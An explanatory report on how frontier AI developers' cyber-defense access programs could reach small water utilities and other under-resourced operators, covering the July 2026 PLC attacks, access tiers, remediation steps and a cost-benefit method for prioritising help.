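# Designing frontier AI developers' cyber defense programs for small and under-resourced operators

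## Small operators and frontier AI: the background

A defender access program gives vetted defenders early, subsidized or less restricted use of an AI developer's models for security work. In 2026, developers of frontier models, the most capable models available at a given time, began to offer them to defenders in this way. Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April, and OpenAI widened its own tiered scheme. According to *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026), large US firms dominated Anthropic's first group of recipients. Small water utilities, rural hospitals and electric cooperatives (customer-owned power companies) also face attackers, but often have nobody on staff who could run such a model or act on its findings. An operator without such staff is a low-capacity recipient. Most of the published evidence about helping these operators comes from the United States, especially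 its water sector.

### One small utility

An imaginary town of 900 people has two wells that feed a storage tank on a hill. The height of the water in the tank creates the pressure in the pipes. A programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer in a cabinet at the pumphouse, starts the well pumps when the water level drops and stops them when the tank is full. The town's operator runs the water system part time and works on the roads the rest of the week. Some years ago, a contractor programmed the controller and added a cellular modem so that they could both check the tank from a phone instead of driving out.

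The controller and the electronics around it are operational technology (OT), the computers that run physical equipment. The town may lose its records if someone attacks the office computer it uses for billing and email, but an attack on the OT can stop the water. OT also tends to be old. Joshua Corman, who works on public safety at the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, told a House of Representatives subcommittee in May that most water systems use OT that was not designed to connect to the internet. Corman (2026) added in *Research-Driven Resilience* that the built-in software can be difficult to update and that much of the sector's equipment has been in service for decades.

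A vulnerability is a weakness that lets someone do something the owner did not intend to allow. An exploit is the technique or code that takes advantage of it. Some vulnerabilities are mistakes in a product's software and are present in every unit sold. The manufacturer can correct them with a patch, a revised version of the software, but may never write one for a model it has retired. If there is a patch, someone still has to install it, which at a water utility can mean updating the equipment in each pumphouse without cutting off the water. Other vulnerabilities come from how a contractor or operator set up the equipment, such as a modem that accepts traffic from anywhere or a password that nobody turned on. A patch does not fix these, so someone has to change a setting or unplug a cable. Remediation includes all of these measures, whether they remove the weakness or only prevent its use.

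The town's controller is also an exposed asset (a device anyone on the internet can reach), because the modem has a public internet address and passes messages straight through. The operator may not know this.

### How many operators are in this position

In February 2025 the United States had nearly 49,500 community water systems, which supply the same residents all year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity of the Municipal Water Sector* (2025). More than 90 percent of them serve fewer than 10,000 people, and about 80.6 percent (some 39,900 systems) serve 3,300 or fewer. Those 39,900 systems together supply only 7.3 percent of the people on community water, an average of roughly 600 people each.

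Corman gave the subcommittee a different total, 53,000 systems. A CyberScoop opinion article, *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (2026), put the number serving 3,300 or fewer people at 45,000. That figure is almost certainly for systems serving fewer than 10,000, because the Congressional Research Service's percentages give about 45,000 for that group.

A program limited to the 9,600 or so water systems that each serve more than 3,300 people would reach almost 93 percent of the people served but leave out four utilities in five. Federal law uses the same threshold. Utilities above it must assess their risks, including risks to their computer systems, and prepare emergency plans. For the rest, this is voluntary. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the federal agency responsible for the sector's security, tried to interpret its existing rules as covering cybersecurity,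 but withdrew the attempt after opposition from the sector and challenges in court. A program that finds a weakness in a small utility therefore can't count on a regulator to make sure it gets fixed.

Few water utilities belong to networks that share threat warnings. Corman said about 420 of 53,000 community systems were members of the Water Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which passes threat information to its members. He also cited a finding that 57 percent of water operators expect to retire within ten years. Basic security lapses are common. The Congressional Research Service noted that in 2024 the EPA found utilities that had never changed default passwords, that shared one login among all staff, or that had left former employees with access.

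Lessons from water carry over only partly to other sectors. Corman observed that hospitals often belong to chains that share leadership and record systems, so one decision can reach dozens of sites, while most water utilities stand alone. Energy and health care also have cybersecurity regulation, though in health care it mostly concerns the privacy of patients' data rather than keeping hospitals running. A rural hospital outside any chain is much more like a small water utility, and many small local governments run their own water systems.

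### The attacks of July 2026

When Corman testified, he could still say that nobody had exploited the water sector's weaknesses at scale. That changed on July 27, and three days later the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) and the EPA published a joint warning, *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026). Utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents, and some of the attacks had degraded water operations.

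The attackers had reached PLCs exposed to the internet. The FBI had seen the activity on only two models, Rockwell Automation's MicroLogix 1100 and 1400, though it advised owners of other brands to take the same precautions. The attackers changed each controller's IP address, the number other machines use to find it on a network, and turned on its password protection with a password they chose. In the imaginary town, the first change would blank the operator's phone display, because the software would be looking for the controller at its old address. The second would lock out the contractor who came to fix the problem.

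According to the FBI and EPA, the effect on a utility's water supply depended on which controller model it had, whether the controller only monitored equipment or also commanded it, and whether staff could switch to manual operation. Utilities reported flooding and loss of pressure, and low pressure can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal government's civilian cyber defense agency, said in an alert the same day that the attacks had led to boil-water notices and long periods of running plants by hand, but it named no utilities (CISA, 2026). At least one organization also found that someone had altered the program inside its controllers at several sites. This is more worrying than a lockout because a pump that follows the wrong instructions may go unnoticed for a while.

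The scale of the attacks is uncertain. In August, CISA said it had observed malicious activity "targeting over 100 internet-exposed systems" in the water sector, as quoted in Food Manufacturing's *Water System PLCs Flooded by Cyber Attacks*. Some headlines, such as SC Media's *Over 100 US water utilities had cyberattacks in July, says CISA*, turned this into a count of utilities, but CISA's figure may include failed attempts and several systems at one utility. CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems* relied on unnamed sources, while the Congressional Research Service's late-August brief, *July 2026 Water System Cyber Incidents* (2026), still gave the number of states as "at least seven." In Minnesota, the attacks affected more than 30 community systems, according to CBS News' *U.S. investigating whether Iran was behind cyberattack on Minnesota water systems*.

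Contractors may partly explain such a cluster. The FBI and EPA noticed that several victims had similar network setups provided by outside companies, and warned that attackers could repeat one success across many customers. The similarity can also help defenders, because if the town's contractor set up a dozen other pumphouses the same way, one conversation with that contractor could lead to fixes at all of them.

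CISA told utilities to take PLCs off the public internet, route any remote access through a protected gateway, turn on passwords and replace default ones, and let only known computers connect. It also recommended keeping a clean backup of each PLC's program. The FBI and EPA added that operators should practice running their plants by hand and set the switch on the PLC that blocks changes to its program. None of these steps requires AI, and neither notice mentions a previously unknown software flaw. But the first step is hard for the town's operator. CISA warned that the modems in question may be missing from records and may escape routine scans, so someone has to find the modem and then set up another way for the contractor to log in.

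Responsibility for the attacks is less certain than much of the commentary suggests. On July 22, days before the wave began, the FBI, CISA and other agencies updated an advisory. *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026) formally blames hackers affiliated with Iran for an earlier campaign against internet-connected controllers. The two notices of July 30 do not name a country. Officials told CBS News that they suspected a link to Iran-backed hackers, and in late August TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026* still described the attribution as uncertain. The CyberScoop article and Musheno's *Mapping Iranian Cyberattacks on U.S. Water Systems* (2026) treat Iranian responsibility as fact.

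*Iran-linked hackers renew targeting of water, energy utilities* (Geller, 2026) reports the most recent evidence, which comes from the security company Palo Alto Networks. It identifies CyberAv3ngers, a group that government and private experts have linked to Iran, as the group behind the earlier attacks on US water utilities. CyberAv3ngers has since begun a new campaign against water and energy companies in the United States and Britain, and has moved from defacing monitoring screens to sabotaging computers that handle safety processes. Together, the evidence makes Iranian responsibility likely but does not prove it, because many attackers could exploit a controller that accepts commands from anyone on the internet. For program design, the attackers' return probably matters more than their nationality.

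### What frontier models change

Frontier models can find previously unknown flaws in widely used software. Anthropic's Claude Mythos has found thousands, some in major operating systems and web browsers, and models from other developers, including Chinese ones, are showing similar abilities, according to CyberScoop. AI systems can also plan, test and carry out attacks in cycles that last minutes or even seconds. Repair has not sped up to match, partly because a patch still needs testing before anyone can trust it on a live system. Ee and Kraprayoon also judged in June that models were much better at finding flaws than at producing patches.

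The town faces danger in two ways. The first is through flaws in its equipment. Corman pointed out that many of the flaws models are finding may be in open-source components, freely shared code that manufacturers build into industrial equipment, often without recording which component went where. The town's controller may therefore contain such a flaw without the manufacturer, the contractor or the town knowing it. The second danger is that AI makes vulnerable targets easier to find. Wastewater Digest's *Federal agencies warn of active cyber threat to Siemens PLCs* describes an advisory in which five federal agencies warned that attackers were using internet scanning services and AI-assisted scripts to pick out vulnerable Siemens controllers at water utilities.

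That second route undermines the protection small operators have relied on, which is that few attackers bothered with them because skilled attackers were scarce and had richer targets. Ee and Kraprayoon argue that this made weak security tolerable for organizations like hospitals and utilities, and that it may quickly stop being tolerable as AI lowers the cost of an attack. The July attacks, which required no new flaw, suggest that weak security was already no longer tolerable for exposed water systems.

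### A head start for defenders

In a May 2025 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, Ee and Kraprayoon coined the term "differential access" for shaping who can use advanced AI cyber capabilities, and on what terms, so that defenders gain more from them than attackers do. In the simplest version, a developer holds back general release of a model and lets chosen defenders use it first, so that they can find and fix flaws before attackers have anything comparable.

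The head start is temporary. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have tended to trail the frontier by about eight months, and a hostile state could build its own model or steal one. The two authors concede that the delay also has drawbacks: it keeps useful products off the market, makes a developer's claims about its model hard for outsiders to check, and gives only some organizations access. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how much gets repaired in the meantime.

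A software company can fix a flaw in its own code and ship the patch, but the town is safer only once somebody has installed that patch in the pumphouse or closed off the modem. The attackers' tools keep improving while the town waits. For industrial equipment, even finding and fixing the flaws started late. Corman told the subcommittee in May that no maker of industrial control systems had received early access through Project Glasswing.

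Ee and Kraprayoon argue that someone must promote access among defenders as well as restrict it for attackers, by providing money, trained people and institutions that can adopt new tools. They doubt the market will do this unprompted, because security companies have little reason to build products for small, scattered customers, and AI developers lack the staff and the knowledge of facilities such as pumphouses. Their case that this gap exists is persuasive, but they cite no trial of their plan to fill it.

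If a developer gave the town direct access to its model, or to a tool built on it, the operator would still need to know what equipment the town owns and how the contractor wired it, ask the model the right questions, and tell a real weakness from a false alarm. The operator would then have to get the weakness fixed, which may mean persuading the contractor to drive out and deciding when the pumps can safely stop. An intermediary, an organization that does some of the work between developer and operator, could take on several of these tasks, but some have to be done at the pumphouse. Someone designing a program for the town therefore has to decide what to deliver to an operator who can't use a model, and who should deliver it.

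## What a program that gives direct model access asks of its recipients

With direct access, the defender runs the model or a tool built on it. Developers set conditions on this access because a model that helps a utility find a vulnerability in its own system would help an intruder find the same one. Anthropic's public models therefore block most security work, and defenders who need the blocked capabilities have to apply for them, according to the company's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). OpenAI vets defenders in a similar way.

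### Who can get in

Project Glasswing started on April 7 with participants Anthropic had chosen. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the program named eleven partners, including Microsoft, Apple, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and admitted more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Participants received Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic did not plan to release to the public, and credits (prepaid use of the developer's models) to cover heavy use. Other organizations spent the next two months lobbying Anthropic for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

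In June Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, with more from power, water and health care than before. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on any member's code could be catastrophic. Anthropic estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, which is more than 100,000 times the population of the imaginary town.

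OpenAI called its own scheme Trusted Access for Cyber. In April, OpenAI named 17 participants in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026). Eight were banks and investment firms, nine were technology or security companies, and none were utilities or hospitals. The scheme is now called Daybreak, and since August it has had two tiers, Blue and Red.

Anthropic made a similar change in October. It merged Glasswing into an enlarged Cyber Verification Program with three tiers and moved the existing Glasswing members into the top one. Any organization can apply to the program, and individuals can apply to its lowest tier. Together the two companies now offer five tiers:

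| Tier | Who can apply | Main checks | What members get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organizations and individuals, including infrastructure operators | Photo ID or business details; a second proof of identity at login; access keys that expire within seven days | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models for incident response, malware analysis and checking suspected flaws |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organizations only, up to 75 users | Evidence of a security program or of testing credentials; background checks; organization-controlled devices | The same models with fewer blocks, for authorized attempts to break in |
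| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organizations only, up to 25 users | In-depth review with the US government | The same models with the fewest blocks, for testing systems such as power grids |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organizations and individual security practitioners | Identification and a professional use | General-purpose frontier models with safeguards adjusted for defensive work |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organizations with separate approval | A further review of the planned work | Models trained specially for security work |

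The Anthropic rows follow Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, its rules for applicants, and the OpenAI rows draw on OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access*, *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* and *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*. From December 15, Anthropic will require even Defense Access members to use a phishing-resistant login, such as a physical security key that a fake login page cannot copy. Anthropic also keeps members' data by default so that it can look for misuse, which a utility should know before it uploads a diagram of its network.

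Anthropic has a separate program for state, local, tribal and territorial governments, which opened in June. It is easier to enter because it offers only publicly available models, with the usual blocks in place. Governments receive credits, written procedures for common security tasks, and weekly group training with other governments. Larger local bodies, such as special districts that run water or power systems, may also get places, according to StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program*. California and Texas joined at the start. A town that owns its waterworks could apply as a local government.

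OpenAI's membership figures are clearer than Anthropic's. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) counted 2,000 approved organizations and workspaces in early September, including cybersecurity companies, defense organizations and law enforcement. The number of separate organizations may be lower, since one organization can hold several workspaces. Anthropic's Glasswing had roughly 200 members after its June expansion, but Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) gives no total for the enlarged program. Johnson's *Anthropic rolls out program for 'long-term commitment' to secure critical infrastructure* (2026) reports that by October Anthropic had offered models and technical support to more than half of the US states, though some of those states may not be using the models.

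### From the application to the pumphouse

Applying for Defense Access would be mostly paperwork for the town's operator. The operator needs the town's legal name, address and registration number, a paid plan, and an account under the town's own email domain if it has one. They also have to confirm that the account meets the login rules and describe the town's security work. Someone used to online forms should be able to finish in an hour or two. Describing the security work is awkward because the town does none, but Anthropic lists infrastructure operators among the tier's intended users and does not ask them to have a security team.

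Anthropic aims to answer Defense Access applications within two days. Approved access turns on automatically on its smaller plans, but on larger ones an administrator has to assign it to the right people. Administrators seem to miss this step often, because Anthropic's FAQ addresses people who have approval and still find their work blocked. The town can probably complete these steps.

The town could not get into Red Team Access. An operator with its own testers has to name the testing team and its leader, supply evidence of their skill, and prove that the organization has a security program. Infrastructure operators may cite a legal security duty as that proof, but the town is too small to fall under the federal duty to assess risks. The most direct test of the town's real weakness would be an authorized attempt to break in through the cellular modem, which is the kind of work Anthropic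 puts in the Red Team tier.

The next step is to connect data, and here the town drops out.

These tools do their best-documented work on source code, the text that programmers write and a computer translates into a working program. Users of Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning product, choose a repository, which is a store of source code, and get back a list of findings, each with the type of weakness, ratings for severity and confidence, and a suggested fix. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes it as a scan of "code you own." A bank or a software company owns a great deal of code, but the code in the town's controller, modem and office computer belongs to the manufacturers, who seldom share it with customers.

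There are ways around this, but they need a specialist. Models can also examine a finished program without its source code, and Anthropic expected Glasswing partners to use Mythos Preview for this. The town would first have to copy the built-in software out of its controller, which its license may forbid, and only the manufacturer could fix any flaw the model found. The modem's settings and the pump program that the contractor wrote are more promising. OpenAI says it accepts requests about systems an applicant owns, operates or has permission to test, so the town could submit both. But exporting the pump program requires the manufacturer's programming software and the controller's password, which the contractor has. The export would take a controls technician perhaps half a day, plus however long the town waits for the visit.

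Anthropic's tiers cover only a member's own systems, so a contractor that joins the program to do the whole job needs a second approval to use the model on behalf of customers. That approval takes about a week, and the contractor must name an officer who signs off on the service. Anthropic can remove a member that serves customers without this approval.

Running the model takes less time than the other work involved. Anthropic told StateScoop that one state's security team found more than 40 vulnerabilities in its systems within hours, but that team presumably knew what it owned and where to point the tool. The town would need someone to write clear instructions about what the model may touch, because an old controller can freeze when it receives unexpected traffic, and the town relies on its controller to fill the tank.

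Somebody then has to check the output, because a model can report a weakness that does not exist or that nobody could reach in practice. A security analyst does this by trying to reproduce the problem on a spare machine, which may take from an hour to several days per finding. According to Anthropic, even members of Glasswing brought in third parties to sort through Mythos Preview's findings. The town has no analyst and no spare controller. An operator who cannot tell a good finding from a bad one may ignore them all or, worse, change a harmless setting.

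Ranking the findings is the one step where the operator is better informed than the model. A severity score describes the flaw in general and doesn't account for whether the tank holds two days of water or six hours, or whether the second well can supply the town alone. Given a short list in plain language, the operator could probably rank the findings quickly. But the town would reach this step only if someone else had done the previous four.

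Testing a fix takes equipment the town lacks, and a flaw in the controller's own software needs a patch that only the manufacturer can write. Deploying the fix requires a visit from the contractor, a period of running the pumps by hand, and a plan for restoring the old version if the new one fails. Testing and deployment are hard for professionals too. Sabin (2026) noted in *Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure* that when Anthropic recruited consultancies and industrial security companies in October to help protect power and water systems, it was unclear how they would test and deploy fixes without disrupting utilities.

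The last step, which is easy to forget, is to confirm that the repair worked. Somebody must check from outside the town's network that the modem no longer responds, and from inside that the pumps still start when the level drops. The outside check takes minutes with the right tool. The contractor could do it, but a check by someone who didn't make the repair is more reliable.

OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) said that many smaller hospitals, water utilities and municipalities lack the capacity to run such models directly, and that the company intended to reach them through intermediaries. OpenAI's September initiative nonetheless gave water and wastewater operators high priority for subsidized access, along with training and technical help. Training might get a utility with an IT department through the middle steps, but it is hard to see how it would do so for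 a person who spends half the week on the roads.

### What happened after the July attacks

After the July attacks on water systems, OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities free credits, Daybreak access and technical assistance. It says teams used the help to review code and system configurations, check findings, develop patches and confirm fixes while the water systems kept running. If so, some recipients completed nearly every step from scan to confirmed repair within about five weeks.

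OpenAI's offer to states and utilities provides the best evidence so far that direct access can help the water sector, but that evidence is thin. OpenAI did not report how many states or utilities accepted, how large they were, or what the patches repaired. Teams that could develop patches had their own code to fix, which suggests they were at state agencies and larger utilities. They could also get help from OpenAI's staff, so the episode can't show how they would have done with the model alone. The configuration review is most relevant to the town, whose main weakness is how the contractor set up the modem.

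OpenAI's other contact with the sector also seems to favor large utilities. Participants in its early September meeting of utilities came from 40 states and the District of Columbia, and their organizations together serve more than half of the US population. Small water systems supply so few people that large utilities must account for most of that reach. OpenAI has also started a pilot for public agencies and water systems with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which passes threat information among state and local governments.

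### Does Glasswing protect the protected?

David Mussington, who led infrastructure security at CISA from 2021 to 2024, sharply criticized Glasswing in the spring. In HSToday's *Mythos Exposes a Bigger Problem in Critical Infrastructure Cyber Defense*, he observed that all of the launch partners were American. They included no allied country's cyber emergency team and no sector risk management agency, a federal agency responsible for the security of one critical sector, as the EPA is for water. They also didn't include the operators he considered most exposed, such as small water utilities, rural electric cooperatives and regional hospitals. He concluded that "Project Glasswing protects the protected" and argued that helping organizations already at the front of the field widens the gap between them and everyone else.

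Some of this is now out of date. The June expansion brought in organizations from other countries and from the water and power sectors. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) reported that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also received access. He was right about federal agencies at the time. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that in April CISA had no access to Mythos Preview, although some other parts of the government did. His point about small operators has held up better, since Anthropic estimated that, for most members, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

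Defenders of the program can reply that small operators never needed to be members. If Microsoft finds and fixes a flaw in Windows, the town's billing computer gets the patch like every other Windows machine. This is roughly Anthropic's reasoning, and many of the June members are vendors maintaining code that many other organizations rely on. Giving each of 39,900 small utilities its own copy of Mythos to search Windows for flaws would make no sense. The reply is strongest for office computers, phones and web browsers, which usually update themselves.

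The chain of fixes is weaker at the pumphouse because Glasswing included no maker of industrial control systems as of May, so nobody could start the chain for the town's controller. Rockwell Automation, which makes the two controller models the FBI saw under attack in July, has since become a founding partner in the program Anthropic launched in October for companies that protect critical infrastructure. But controllers do not normally update themselves, so somebody still has to install Rockwell's patches at the pumphouse, and no patch helps with the modem.

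The two sides are partly talking about different systems. Mussington's criticism holds for operational technology and the way equipment is set up, while the reply holds for ordinary office software. He proposes extending access to small operators through the sector agencies, but access alone would not be enough because, as he acknowledges, these operators have no security teams able to deploy and operate such tools.

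He also reported in his article, to make a different point, that frontier models completed on average only 1.3 of 7 steps in realistic simulated attacks on industrial control systems, because their training contained little about the specialized protocols these systems use. A model that weak on industrial equipment would also have given the town poor advice. The figure is probably out of date, because Anthropic has since released several stronger Mythos models.

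### Passwords first

Many security professionals would tell the town to forget about frontier models, and the official advice after the July attacks supports them. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* collected several versions of this view over the summer. Morgan Adamski of the consultancy PwC said that companies should focus on the fundamentals with or without access, meaning strict control over who can log in to what and a routine for installing updates. The article also cited Verizon's annual study of breaches, which found that at least one in five incidents last year hit a company with fewer than 1,000 employees, and that only about a quarter of those attacks exploited a vulnerability.

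Another argument in the same article is that cheaper models are good enough. Phil Venables, a former head of security at Google Cloud, said that companies shut out of Mythos could run an ordinary model on their code and still find plenty to worry about. The security company Aisle, which combines several models, found six of 18 recently disclosed flaws in Curl, a widely used open-source tool for moving data, while Mythos Preview found one. It isn't clear that both searched equally hard, but the result suggests that a defender need not wait for admission to an exclusive program. This changes little for the town, because a cheaper model also needs source code and a competent user.

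Direct access is also easy to lose. In June the US government shut off access to Mythos 5, Glasswing's next model, and at first restored it only to a limited group of approved organizations. A utility that had built its defense around that model would have had to manage without it for weeks, while a fix such as disconnecting a modem would have stayed in place. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw a member's access if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

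The "basics first" argument is right about the order of work, and Anthropic concedes part of it. It wrote in October that critical infrastructure is "hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix," as Johnson reported. But small utilities have heard this advice for years, and not all have followed it. The town still needs somebody to find the modem, work out the right settings for that model, and get the contractor to act.

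A model could help with some of this, and a publicly available one would often be enough. Under Anthropic's rules, nobody needs special admission to use its models for patching known problems or sorting security alerts. The operator could photograph the label on the modem, ask what the CISA alert means for that device, and get a draft email to the contractor in a few minutes. The contractor should still check the advice, because a wrong setting on a pump controller can cause the same kind of harm as an attack. If the town kept a clean copy of its pump program, a model might also explain in plain words what someone had changed, which would have helped the organization that found altered programs at several sites in July.

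Frontier models matter more for flaws that basic security measures don't fix. A town that follows CISA's advice will put its remote access behind a protected gateway. But the gateway is also software, and an attacker with a strong enough model may find a previously unknown flaw in it. Changing passwords would not stop that attack. The company that makes the gateway has the source code and the engineers to look for such a flaw first, so it is a far better candidate for direct model access than the town.

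## Choosing which small operators to help first

Any program that sends people to small utilities will have too few people to visit them all. In October the consultancy Accenture, the industrial security company Dragos and the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, offered free tools and training to 500 utilities. Any US water, wastewater, electric or gas utility with less than $100 million in annual revenue can apply, and the companies say 97 percent of utilities fall below that limit (Greig, 2026, *Tech trio launches $10 million initiative to help under-resourced utilities bolster cybersecurity*). If that share holds for community water systems alone, about 48,000 of them are eligible for the 500 places.

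If the eligibility cut-off is that loose, the program still has to do nearly all of the choosing. Without a written selection procedure, places will tend to go to operators that apply first or already have connections. The procedure should define who is eligible and then rank the eligible operators.

### Who is eligible

The simplest test is how many people an operator serves. The Water Information Sharing and Analysis Center (WaterISAC) used to offer free membership to rural utilities serving fewer than 3,300 people, and in July it raised the limit to 10,000 for a pilot that takes applications until the end of the year. The change brought roughly 5,000 more community water systems within the size limit. But applicants must also belong to the National Rural Water Association, whose state affiliates have just over 31,000 member utilities, according to WaterISAC (2026). About 45,000 community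 systems serve fewer than 10,000 people, so at least 14,000 systems that meet the size limit can't apply.

Population is easy to check because the EPA keeps records of it, but it is a poor guide just above the pilot's population cutoff. Nicole Tisdale, a former White House and congressional cybersecurity official, gave a House subcommittee a list of attacked towns in May. According to her *Written Testimony of Nicole Tisdale* (2026), Chinese military hackers spent at least nine months inside the water utility of Littleton, Massachusetts, which has just under 10,500 residents. Arkansas City, Kansas, with just under 12,000, had to run its plant by hand after an incident in 2024. Both towns are probably a little too big for the pilot.

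A revenue limit can be used in any sector, but the same limit admits larger operators in some sectors than in others. If a household pays $600 a year for water and $1,800 for electricity, a water utility reaches $100 million in revenue at about 167,000 households and a power company at about 56,000. A city water department with its own security team could therefore compete for a place with the imaginary town of 900. Dragos also runs an older free program for utilities in the United States and Canada, the *Community Defense Program*. It applies the $100 million limit to the parent company, which stops a small subsidiary of a large group from taking a place. But participants must supply the hardware that runs the software, and that may be what keeps the smallest utilities out.

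Anthropic's program for governments selects participants by ownership. StateScoop reported that the smaller governments it admits can request up to $100,000 in credits. A town can therefore apply, and a county office that runs no essential equipment could be admitted, but electric cooperatives and nonprofit rural hospitals are ineligible.

OpenAI gives priority to operators of essential services and to "organizations with limited security resources," without setting a numerical cutoff. This is closer to what matters than a cutoff, but someone has to judge every case. CISA (2025) decides eligibility separately for each shared service it offers to critical infrastructure. That is sensible because a program can send a threat bulletin to every operator but can't visit them all.

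All of these tests are meant to show whether anyone at the operator could do the work. A program could ask directly whether the operator or any parent company employs someone whose main job is security. The town's operator could answer in a two-minute phone call, and the program could check the answer against population or revenue.

### Reach and consequence

Ee and Kraprayoon describe two ways to decide whom to help first. Ranking by reach starts with companies that serve many customers, such as security service companies and cloud providers, because improving their tools helps everyone who uses them. Ranking by consequence starts with the operators whose failure would do the most damage. Among civilian operators, they would begin with energy, water, transport and communications.

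People often measure reach by the number of people an operator serves, as OpenAI did in describing its September meeting of utilities. By that measure, the town of 900 ranks near the bottom. In Ee and Kraprayoon's sense, the contractor who set up a dozen pumphouses has the reach, and helping the contractor also helps the town. Reach is therefore a good criterion for choosing intermediaries but a poor one for choosing small operators.

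Corman's own project, UnDisruptable27, is an example of ranking by consequence. It helps water utilities prepare for destructive attacks, and it had money for about a dozen pilot communities. The project began with services in energy, food, health care and water whose loss for 24 to 48 hours would contribute to deaths or panic. Corman set aside energy and health care because they are more mature and regulators already cover their cybersecurity, and food because stockpiles would delay the harm by weeks. He then narrowed the work on water to the 6,000 towns with hospitals, and to attacks that wreck equipment. He accepted that other important water customers, such as power companies, might gain less.

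The weakest step is excluding health care, because an independent rural hospital can have a regulator but no security staff.

Recovery time deserves more weight than it usually gets. Ee and Kraprayoon note that a well-protected part of the power grid may recover in hours, while a water plant could take days. Recovery times vary even more among water systems. In July attackers hit Braham, Minnesota, which has about 1,700 residents and two public works employees, according to the University of Minnesota Water Resources Center's *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems*. Staff noticed that the well feeding the water tower was malfunctioning, isolated the system, restored a backup and restarted the plant in 90 minutes. Nobody lost water, because the tower usually holds two days' supply, according to ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls*.

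Corman describes the severe end of the range, where an attacker who controls the valves can open and shut them fast enough to burst a main, or run the pumps until they burn out. Replacing heavy equipment can take months, or years if many utilities need it at once. Hours of storage, a backup of the controller's program and the ability to run by hand account for much of the difference between Braham and that outcome. An operator can report all three over the phone, and they are more informative than the number of people served.

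Population also understates the damage when a water system supplies a critical customer such as a hospital or military base. Most hospitals can run for two to four hours without water, or less than one hour in peak summer heat, before they must close and move their patients. Tisdale says that more than 400 US military installations depend on civilian water systems, many of them rural. In Cape Canaveral, Florida, a town of fewer than 10,000 people, a hurricane in 2017 damaged the bridge that carried the only water main to an Air Force base.

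Finally, weaknesses cluster. Small Wars Journal's *Mapping Iran’s Cyberattack on American Water Infrastructure* (2026) lists 36 attacked systems in Minnesota, 9 in Michigan and 3 in Georgia. Shared contractors may be part of the reason, so it makes sense to rank a contractor's customers as a group when it serves many towns.

### Benefit per dollar

Storage, hospitals and contractors pull in different directions, and a program needs some way to combine them with cost. A simple rule is:

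benefit per dollar = p × L × r × a / c

The loss a program can expect to prevent in one year for each dollar it spends is p × L × r × a / c. Here p is the chance of a damaging attack in a year, L is the loss it would cause, r is the share of that risk the help would remove if the operator put it in place, a is the chance that the operator does so, and c is the cost of the help. A repair that lasts five years prevents about five times as much loss per dollar as the one-year figure shows.

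All the numbers below are invented.

| Operator | p | L | r | a | c | Benefit per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water system, 2,500 people | 0.05 | $2 million | 0.6 | 0.5 | $5,000 | 6.0 |
| Water system, 60,000 people | 0.03 | $20 million | 0.2 | 0.8 | $40,000 | 2.4 |
| Rural hospital | 0.08 | $5 million | 0.2 | 0.4 | $30,000 | 1.1 |

The small water system has a 5 percent annual chance of a $2 million loss, so its expected loss is $100,000 a year. The help would prevent 60 percent of that loss, or $60,000, but the operator has an even chance of carrying out the help, so the expected benefit is $30,000 a year. Dividing by the $5,000 cost gives 6.0, the expected annual benefit per dollar spent.

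The small system comes first because its problem is cheap to fix. A program that ranked by risk alone would help it last, since its expected loss is far below the larger system's $600,000 a year and the hospital's $400,000. But the small system probably has something like the town's open modem, and closing that removes most of the danger. The larger system has presumably closed its modems already, and the hospital has hundreds of computers to protect. For the $40,000 it would spend on the larger system, a program could help eight small ones and prevent $240,000 of expected loss a year instead of $96,000.

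The number a program can change most easily is a, the probability that the operator acts. If the program only sends instructions, the operator still has to find the time and persuade the contractor. If it sends a technician to do the work, a might double. At the same cost, that would raise the small system's score from 6.0 to 12.0 and the hospital's from 1.1 to 2.1. The larger system was already likely to act, so its score would rise only to 3.0 even if it were certain to act.

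Doubling *a* raises the score as long as the total cost less than doubles. If a technician's visit adds $3,000 to the original $5,000, the small system scores 7.5. The visit alone prevents another $30,000 of expected loss, or $10 per dollar spent, while sending advice to another small system would prevent only $6 per dollar. The $10 figure assumes the visit raises *a* to 1, which is optimistic, but at 0.9 the visit would still prevent $8 per dollar. On these numbers, a program should finish helping one small system before it sends advice to another.

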